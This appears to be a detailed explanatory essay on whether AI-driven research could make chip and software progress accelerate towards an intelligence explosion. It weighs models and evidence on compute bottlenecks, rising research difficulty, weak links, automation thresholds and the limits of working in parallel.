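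In the central case, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last, so the feedback adds little and most of the acceleration comes from the initial jump. Without any further acceleration, an eightfold jump would produce eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of AI progress overall. Three years of overall progress in a year would require a jump of at least sixfold, and ten years would require at least twentyfold. About 60% of Forethought's range for the jump lies above the first threshold and about 17% above the second. Those shares nearly match the simulation's results, so the headline odds seem to depend mainly on a guess about the size of the jump. Forethought itself has little confidence in the specific numbers.

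Training runs, which can take three months or more, could limit how short software's doubling time gets, as manufacturing does for chips. But better algorithms can shorten them. Eth and Davidson give the example of a company that uses a thirtyfold gain in efficiency to train a system ten times as large in a third of the time. When Forethought reran the simulation with part of each gain spent on faster training, the odds changed by at most two percentage points. Chan and colleagues are less sure, because nobody has direct evidence on how far companies can shorten training runs or do without them.

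### Computing power for experiments

The hardest problem for the software view is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. They test ideas by training models, and a million researchers sharing the same chips could run no more experiments than a thousand could. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to a software explosion.

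How serious it is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for research effort is

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is the computing power for experiments, L is the amount of thinking and γ is the weight on computing power. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for missing experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and research effort can never rise above γ^(1/ρ) times its present level, however many researchers there are. The same research note gives an example with ρ at −0.2, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. The figures below give both inputs equal weight and set λ to 1.

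| σ | Fastest possible software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | no ceiling |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| close to 0 | no faster |

A bottleneck therefore doesn't rule out doublings of weeks or even days. At 32 times the present pace, software that now doubles every 4.5 months would double in under a week, at least until ideas became harder to find. At σ = 0.5, each doubling would still take more than two months. Forethought's simulation assumes σ is exactly 1. If σ were below about 0.7, this formula would rule out the sixfold pace that the simulation needs to fit three years of progress into one.

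Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. (Whitfill also co-produced the estimates of r.) They show that an explosion requires r to be above 1 if σ is above 1, as in the simpler models, and β to be negative if σ is below 1. A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

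To estimate σ, they looked at how companies responded to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more computing power per employee. The equation is

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w their wage and p the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu fitted it to 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got a σ of 2.58, so a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58% rise in computing power per employee. On this evidence, the two inputs are strong substitutes, and a software explosion is plausible.

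A second version of the model points the other way. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that as the largest models grow, experiments may have to grow with them, because a trick that works in a small model can fail in a large one. What matters then is the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model:

E = x · (computing power for research / computing power for training the frontier model)

Here x is the saving from smaller experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. Although each unit of computing power became cheaper, frontier models grew so fast that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. Including the size of training runs lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing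 without extra experiments.

The data are not enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also sensitive to their choices. It drops to 1.49 if the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of computing is calculated another way. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar across their checks, but 0.89 implies complements rather than substitutes.

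A σ near zero is also hard to reconcile with the history of software. If the number of frontier-sized experiments had stayed constant and extra researchers had added nothing, software progress should have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Yet the computation needed for a given level of performance kept halving about every eight months over roughly the same period. Either companies were running more large experiments than Whitfill and Wu assumed, or researchers were learning more from each one.

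### Whether small experiments are enough

Eth and Davidson reply that better software lets researchers run experiments with less computing power. If an improvement let researchers train a system as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that level. This helps as long as researchers can keep learning from models of that level, but not if experiments must stay close to the frontier. The same improvement would let companies train a more capable frontier model, so the number of frontier-sized experiments would stay the same.

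Their better reply is that researchers can extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed saving of this kind raises the number of experiments once and doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change those conditions, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that the saving kept growing. Chan and colleagues consider this plausible because more research could improve the methods. They also accept that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, and they call the evidence mixed.

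According to Eth and Davidson, AI researchers could also waste less computing power by removing bugs before a run begins, stopping it once the result is clear and choosing experiments more carefully. They could shift to prompting and fine-tuning, which need relatively little computing power, or even to a kind of AI that needs no training. Eth and Davidson don't assume that these measures would fully compensate for fixed hardware, so they cut their estimate of r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves the outcome open.

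AI researchers expect computing power to limit their progress, but not to prevent a speedup. Those interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027*, which Forethought cites, thought that a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow their progress by about 40%. Five researchers in another survey expected full automation to make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. These are the opinions of a handful of people. And if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold on the same chips, each would have a thousandth of the computing power, which is a much deeper cut than the tenfold one considered in the interviews.

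Even if experiments have to grow with frontier models, more chips could help for a while, because a company could keep its frontier model the same size and spend all its new computing power on experiments. If that power grew as fast as the world's stock of computing power, most recently 2.6-fold a year, the number of frontier-sized experiments would double about every nine months. But most of that growth comes from rising budgets. Once spending levelled off, the number of experiments a company could afford would grow only as fast as the computing power a dollar buys, which now doubles every 1.7 years, and software progress would depend on better chips.

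## The case that neither would speed up much

Some people doubt that AI would shorten doubling times by much for either chips or software. They point out that computers have helped design better computers for decades without runaway improvement. Economists add that the slowest step in any process holds back the rest. A calculation from September 2026 also suggests that AI does not yet help AI research enough for the feedback to sustain itself.

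### Fifty years of feedback

The computer scientist Ed Felten made a historical case against a speedup in four January 2018 posts on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that the speed and capacity of computers had doubled steadily every 18 months for roughly fifty years, which makes 33 doublings, or about a ten-billion-fold improvement. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect doubling times to shrink towards zero, although Solomonoff's equations provide one if their assumptions hold. He also thought that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment, noting that the growth rate of the human population had itself risen from 0.001% a year to 1%.

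*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* applies the historical argument to chips. Chip designers depend on software that needs a lot of computing power, and better chips run that software more efficiently. If this feedback were enough to cause an explosion, one should have begun already.

Felten's second post for CITP suggests why the feedback might be weak. For more than thirty years, computers and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the playing strength of chess programs rose in a straight line. Felten measured strength by Elo rating, a scale on which a player 100 points ahead of an opponent can expect to win 64% of the points. If designing machines is like playing chess, a far more intelligent machine would be only slightly better at designing its successor. Felten expressed this by making the rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

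dI/dt ∝ log I

Intelligence I then grows only a little faster than linearly, so each doubling takes nearly twice as long as the one before, even if machines do all the design work. This corresponds to an r of about one half in the research equation when λ is 1.

Readers objected that the straight line depends on the scale, since raising a fixed number to the power of the Elo rating makes the same record exponential. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) concedes that any measure can be rescaled, but defends Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI. The choice of scale matters less for chips, since buyers pay for computations per second. Chess is also an odd model for chip research because the best programs are close to perfect play. The same post puts perfect play at a rating of around 3600 and the program AlphaZero at perhaps 3500. Chips have physical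 limits too, but how far away those limits are is a separate question from how much a better designer can achieve before reaching them.

In the last post, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten considered tasks on which AI makes fewer and fewer errors. AI adds nothing until it makes fewer errors than people, then adds a lot quickly, then adds little more because few errors remain. Automating a research task of this kind would speed up chip research once but would not make every later doubling shorter. Felten acknowledged that a better solution to one task might make others easier, which would add to the gain.

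### What earlier tools left to people

The usual reply is that earlier tools took over only a small part of the research, so better computers could speed up only that part. Suppose design software does a fifth of the work behind each doubling and people do the rest. Even infinitely fast computers would then shorten a two-year doubling only to about 19 months. If AI did all the work, the speed of human work would no longer limit the doubling time, though experiments and factories still could.

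In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers ten years older or newer would change an 18-month doubling time by only about a month. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a computer from 1998. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old computers together, at a cost that would be an insignificant part of its income. He acknowledged that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder on old machines.

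*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) provides better evidence for the reply. It finds that at least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks that year, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks, so a record of better tools doing the same tasks may be a poor guide to what would happen if AI took over the rest.

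The evidence is weaker for the computer industry itself. If the industry had stopped automating new tasks in 1987, it would have lost at least 20% of its productivity growth, compared with 50% or more in car making, retail and software. These figures also describe production in general, and much of the underlying data is guesswork. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic".

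By those estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people was therefore large at first and shrank by about 1.7% a year. For the reply to hold, people must have kept enough of the research to limit its pace. The reply also leaves open how long AI would take to change that. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* allows for a transition lasting from months to decades, during which progress could become twice or a hundred times as fast.

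### Weak links

Sceptics can accept this reply and still doubt that AI will take over enough of the research. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls tasks like choosing the matrix "weak links" because they limit output however fast everything else becomes.

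Jones and Tonetti calculate how much production would grow if machines did some of the tasks infinitely well and the rest stayed as they are:

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of total cost, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, automating a third of the economy, roughly all the work people could do remotely on a computer, would raise output by 18%.

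Chip research is a tiny part of the economy, so these totals don't limit its speed. But applying the formula to the research itself gives the share of it that AI would have to take over. The figures below set λ to 1 and assume that AI does its share instantly and at no cost. They include the eightfold speedup needed for three-month doublings.

| σ between research tasks | Share AI must do to double the pace | Share AI must do for eight times the pace |
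|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 0.75 | 21% | 50% |

Nobody has measured σ for the tasks in chip research. If it is 0.3, chip doublings would still take more than three months as long as people did even 1% of the research. But at the same σ, automating 90% of the research would cut a two-year doubling to about nine months. Weak links therefore give good reason to expect a delay, but less reason to expect little speedup overall.

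The delay could be long. In one simulation, Jones and Tonetti let automation continue as it has in the past, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 but does not explode until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation may come earlier than even this faster simulation allows. The simulation has growth of 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. Much depends on the estimates of past automation, which are fragile. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

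In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. Their argument is mainly about the use of AI, so it could be right even if AI companies were improving their software very quickly.

### A threshold of 15% per point

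Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They measured AI systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and multiplied three quantities:

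(returns to research) × (research gained per index point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They used 6.5 for the last term, the number of points the index rises when training computation grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They assumed that better algorithms raise the index as much as more computation does. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each index point must make research at least 15% more productive.

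A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. At the threshold, those points double research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take as long as the last. Above the threshold, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, Anthropic would have had to get 15% more research done by switching to it.

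To see how close AI companies are to this, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points more. They took the benefit of AI to engineers in early 2025 as roughly zero, because studies had not clearly found any. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The gain per point is then

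ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or 9%, which is below the threshold. To reach 15% per point over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research about twelve times as productive.

The true figure may be well under 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and faster engineers don't speed up research in proportion, because it also needs computing power for experiments. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Putting those answers into the same formula gives only 2% to 4% per point.

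The threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because they cover different stages of training. At tenfold a year, with research inputs still growing threefold, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so the 9% estimate would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. At 1.5-fold a year, the threshold would be 42%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies use so many AI systems for coding, which would raise the threshold. The conclusion that feedback is "not currently strong enough" therefore depends on which measurement of algorithmic progress is right.

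An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last nine points, the feedback would already have reached 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point is probably rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The data are also mismatched, because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points came from Opus 4.8.

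AI companies could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing more data. Outsiders know little about how much computation went into models trained since 2024, which makes recent algorithmic progress hard to estimate. They also have almost no figures on what share of companies' research budgets goes to running AI systems rather than to staff and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

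Passing the threshold might still produce only a temporary speed-up. If two parts of a training process use equal amounts of computation and AI can improve only one of them, the whole process can become at most twice as efficient, even if the improved part eventually needs almost no computation. AI may be especially good at improving algorithms when it can check results cheaply, and worse at finding ideas that need long, expensive experiments. Political resistance could also slow the growth of computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

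Cunningham and colleagues calculate only for software and leave hardware research to future work, so their 15% is not an estimate of how much AI would have to help chip engineers.

### Company figures and forecasts

Cunningham and colleagues report other company figures that show AI doing much more of the work. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers at the company, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

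None of these figures shows that algorithms are improving faster. More code can mean longer programs or more experiments that lead nowhere, and choosing well is only one part of research. OpenAI's figure is better evidence for the reply to the historical argument than for an acceleration. The share grew 100-fold, so it cannot have started above 1%, and OpenAI was therefore using very little of its research computing power for AI coders until early 2026. This means the earlier record gives little evidence about what happens when AI coders do a large part of the work.

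Forecasters have given modest odds of a large speedup. Cunningham and colleagues note that in a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 8%. If effective compute now doubles about every three months, tripling its growth rate would cut the doubling time to about one month. More spending on chips could contribute to such a rise, so even these odds cover more than AI speeding up its own research.

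In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are compatible, because AI could automate the research without making it much faster. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. They say that AI research by AI systems could speed progress up, and that shortages of data or energy could slow it down. The forecasters in METR's study gave their odds before any of the 2026 company figures existed.

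## Whether chip research yields enough to outrun its rising difficulty

Each doubling of transistor counts has taken more research than the last. If AI systems did the research, doubling times would shrink only if the systems' computing power grew faster than the amount of research needed for each doubling.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known measurement of the rising difficulty. It found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But the same data imply that chip research has yielded unusually large gains, with transistor counts doubling about five times for every doubling of research effort.

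### Eighteen times the researchers

Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of researchers from spending, using a method from their 2017 working paper of the same title. They added up the research and development (R&D) budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment around the world, then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, although the companies spent some of it on equipment and materials. Between 1971 and 2014, this number rose 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year.

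They assumed that Moore's law held throughout, with transistor counts growing at a continuous rate of 35% a year. They defined research productivity as this growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Because the growth rate stayed the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

The exponent β, which stands for rising difficulty in the research equation, is the growth rate of research effort divided by that of the technology, if λ is 1:

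β = 6.8% / 35% ≈ 0.2

Over those 43 years, research effort doubled a little over four times and transistor counts doubled more than 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Each doubling of transistor counts therefore needed only about 15% more research effort than the one before. If AI systems did the research, each doubling of computing power per dollar would raise the available effort by 100%, well above the 15% increase needed for the next doubling.

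Few other fields look like this. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4, so each doubling of productivity would take about ten times as much research as the last. Research productivity fell at similar rates across the economy (5.3% a year) and in chips (6.8%), but chips went through many doublings while it fell, and the economy went through very few.

### Which research counts

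The 18-fold rise depends on whose spending is counted. Intel's research, for example, spread far beyond chip-making, and the share of its patents in semiconductors fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Bloom and colleagues therefore tried several measures. The values of β and r below are calculated from their figures, assuming λ = 1 and a two-year doubling time.

| Research spending counted | Rise, 1971–2014 | β | r |
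|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's spending, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 0.14 | 7.2 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| Main estimate, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Intel and AMD only, scaled by patents | 352-fold | 0.39 | 2.5 |

Even the least favourable measure gives an r well above 1. It is also the least representative, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and its growth mostly reflects a small company becoming a large one.

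In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues' conclusion depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assumed that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over the same period. This is a fair objection to the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper, but it doesn't affect r, which compares doublings of research with doublings of transistors and so doesn't depend on how an idea is defined.

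Guzey and colleagues' second objection is that the count of researchers is not robust. They first halve the 8-fold rise by assuming that semiconductor research now serves twice as many uses, such as solar cells and sensors. They then suppose that the most talented people moved into software, which would cancel the rest of the rise. They present this as a hypothetical and think it implausible that the true number of researchers needed stayed constant. But if they are even partly right, chip research has become harder more slowly than Bloom and colleagues thought. A fourfold rise would put r at nearly 11.

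r could be lower because Bloom and colleagues tracked transistors per chip, whereas the number of AI researchers a budget can run depends on computations per dollar. If research effort grew at the same rate and performance doubled every 2.3 years, as it has for AI chips, r would be about 4.5. The cost of a transistor may also have stopped falling in 2011, near the end of the period they studied, so returns over the past decade could be lower than the long-run average.

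### Feedback between fields

Some progress in chips came from outside the chip industry. Bloom and colleagues give the example of a discovery in another branch of materials science that leads to a better chip. Such a discovery makes chip researchers look more productive in their figures than they were, so an r of 5 may give the industry's own research too much credit.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an innovation network in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if technological and economic feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of research. The technological feedback comes from better chips and software, which improve the research behind both. The economic feedback comes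 from higher output, which pays for more research.

A simplified version of the condition can be worked out by hand. Take chip research alone, and suppose that AI does a share f of the tasks while a fixed number of people do the rest. If 1% more AI labour raises total research effort by f%, and λ is 1, the research equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(f−β)

Doublings get shorter if f is larger than β. If β is 0.2, automating 20% of chip research (f = 0.2) would keep chips doubling at a steady pace without any more human researchers, because twice as much AI labour would raise total effort by the 15% that the next doubling needs. If more than 20% were automated, each doubling would be shorter than the last.

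With software and the wider economy included, the condition has three terms:

f_chips/β_chips + f_software/β_software + e > 1

The first two terms are added because AI labour depends on both the chips and the software that runs on them. The last term, e, is the percentage by which output, and so the computing power the economy can afford, rises when AI labour rises by 1%. If software's β is 1 and AI does the same share of chip and software research, the first two terms come to 6f, and the threshold is one-sixth, or 17%. If AI also does that share of the work in production and in all other research, β is 3.4 for general technology, and a third of output goes to the owners of capital, then e is about 1.4f and the threshold falls to 13%.

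Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which growth became infinite within six years. It assumed fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors. The simplified condition suggests why so little automation outside software could matter. If β for software is 1, fully automated software research contributes 1, just enough to sustain steady growth. Automating 5% of chip research adds 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, and the economy adds about 0.07. Even if software's returns were only 0.7, the total would be slightly above 1.

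These low thresholds assume that plenty of AI work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of human work on others. It can't if slow progress on a few tasks holds back the whole research effort. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, automating 20% of chip research would make it at most 25% faster, even with unlimited AI labour. Further progress would depend on how soon AI took over the other 80%. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

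### Doublings from 24 months to under three

If AI does all chip research, the problem of tasks left to people disappears. The figures below, in months, illustrate this case, assuming that AI's research effort grows in proportion to chip performance and that the first doubling takes 24 months. Each later doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. The first column uses the r of 5 implied by the main estimate. The second uses the lowest r in the table of spending measures. The third keeps r at 5 but halves λ, which means extra researchers duplicate more of each other's work.

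| Doubling | r = 5, λ = 1 | r = 2.5, λ = 1 | r = 5, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| 3rd | 7.9 | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 4th | 4.5 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| 5th | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 6th | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 8th | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 9th | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Time until doublings take three months or less | 4.2 years | 5.1 years | 7.4 years |

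Doubling times still shrink to months when these figures account for the rising difficulty of research. The 1996 series assumed that every doubling took the same amount of work. Halving r delays the three-month pace by less than a year, while halving λ delays it by more than three years.

### How much extra researchers add

The chip data contain almost no information about λ. Research effort and transistor counts both grew at steady rates, so we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 and a λ of 0.05 with a β of 0.01 both fit the data. Both pairs give an r of 5, but with the second, doubling the number of researchers would make chips improve only 3.5% faster.

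Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, make this criticism of the estimate for the whole economy and say a similar one applies to the other fields. They accept that the estimate of r should be reliable if λ is well above zero. But they find no support for that assumption in the paper they criticize or in its data, so believing it requires independent reasons.

The chip industry gives particular reason for doubt because companies often treated the next doubling as a target, as Bloom and colleagues mention. If they spent whatever it took to meet that target, the record shows what a two-year doubling cost, but not whether twice the money would have produced a one-year doubling.

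Bloom and colleagues chose a λ of 1 for several reasons. Less talented researchers earn less, so measuring effort by spending already gives them less weight. The choice also doesn't change their main finding that research productivity fell. They expected duplication to be a bigger problem if an industry tried to double its research within a year than if research grew gradually.

The last reason is a problem for forecasts about AI, because AI research could grow very suddenly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts this speed as an advantage. Chip research took more than four decades to grow 18-fold, but according to the paper, a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks if it had to add more. If λ is 1, an 18-fold jump in effort would cut a two-year doubling time to about six weeks. If λ is 0.5, the doubling time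 would be nearly six months. But Bloom and colleagues would expect a lower λ for a jump within hours than in their own data.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that λ should be closer to 1 for AI than for people, because a growing field has to hire less able researchers, whereas the millionth copy of an AI system is as able as the first. That is a good reason to raise a λ estimated from headcount, but not to go above the 1 that Bloom and colleagues used, since they had already adjusted for talent through pay.

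Another problem is that their method converts all spending into researchers, including money spent on test wafers, microscopes and other equipment. AI could double the thinking without adding equipment. If thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, as Forethought assumes, the exponent on thinking would be 0.6 instead of 1, and the gap between 0.6 and β would be 0.4. The last column of the table has the same gap, so the doubling time would follow the same path and reach three months after about seven years.

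If λ were 0.5 as well, the gap would shrink to 0.2. Chips would then need 15 doublings and more than 13 years to reach the three-month pace. Companies could shorten that time by buying more equipment, as Davidson and colleagues assume in their model's economic feedback, but each piece would have to be built and paid for.

### Limits to working in parallel

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. If λ were constant, each doubling of the number of researchers would speed up progress by the same proportion, and a large enough team could double a chip's performance in ten minutes. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. They have to find an improvement,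 install it and test it, usually several times over, and adding more engineers can't remove the waiting between these steps.

Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, labour or the technology for dividing it up. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one such technology, because engineers could test many changes at once. A system that coordinates a team of AI agents would be another. Trammell thinks researchers have historically been the scarcer of the two, but automation could reverse that.

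The outcome depends on how fast the technology for working in parallel improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly, an explosion may still happen but take longer. If it improves only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation could speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

Chip research gets harder slowly enough that doublings could keep getting shorter even if the number of researchers who could usefully work at once grew more slowly than chip performance. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, that number would have to grow by more than 15% with each doubling of performance. If it grew by 41%, each doubling would take about a fifth less time than the one before, compared with more than two-fifths less in the first column of the table. Limits on parallel work may therefore be more likely to slow the acceleration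 than to stop it, unless some steps in chip research can't be divided at all.

AIs doing research should also be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything the others know and share code and experimental records immediately, so Trammell expects a large one-off jump in how many can work together. But copies of the same system tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

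Nobody has measured how these effects balance out. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. His example problem is training a small language model more efficiently. The results would apply less to chip research, where many tests involve physical materials.

### When the equation runs to infinity

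In the first column of the table, infinitely many doublings would fit into 4.7 years. The philosopher Toby Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this. He argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that equations that predict it can still describe part of an explosion well, as an exponential curve can describe the early growth of a population that later runs out of food. He also shows that growth can keep accelerating forever without becoming infinite at any particular date. For example, if the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log A, the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

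More important for chips, Ord includes the wait for the next chip, which the research equation leaves out. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period, and growth never becomes infinite, however much each trip achieves. Growth could become infinite only if the generation time fell towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period.

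"Quickly enough" means that generation times shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the times fall towards zero, but the total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on has no upper limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations have passed. If the nth takes 1/n² of a year, they all fit into about 20 months. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with noticing this difference for computers that design their successors. It would be enough for the tenth generation to be 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth 10,000 times as fast, which is slower growth than doubling every generation.

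Doubling time can be shorter than the time between chip generations. A company that released one generation a year would reach a three-month doubling time if each generation were 16 times as good as the last, which is four doublings. A fixed manufacturing time limits how short the doubling time can get only if each generation brings a single doubling. But to achieve several doublings in one generation, researchers would have to work out a long series of improvements without building and testing the chips in between.

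Waiting for new chips can slow the acceleration considerably. If the AI researchers in the first column of the table moved to new chips only once a year, chips would improve by 30% in the first year and about 4.5-fold in the sixth. They would reach a three-month doubling time only in the seventh year, compared with a little over four years when feedback is continuous. Growth would still be faster than exponential, but it would never become infinite.

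The wait also varies widely between kinds of research. According to Ord, AI companies can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds and improve its main training in months, but designing a successor to EUV lithography, which prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, takes decades. He expects AI to shorten each of these waits substantially but doubts that any could approach zero. An explosion might then accelerate for a period, settle into much faster exponential growth once the waits were as short as possible, and level off near some final limit.

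Ord also warns against judging whether an explosion will happen from returns over a limited period, because the outcome depends on returns over the whole range. The r of 5 describes about 21 doublings of transistor counts that people achieved between 1971 and 2014. This is evidence that chip progress could accelerate, but it doesn't rule out much lower returns in future doublings.

### How much room is left

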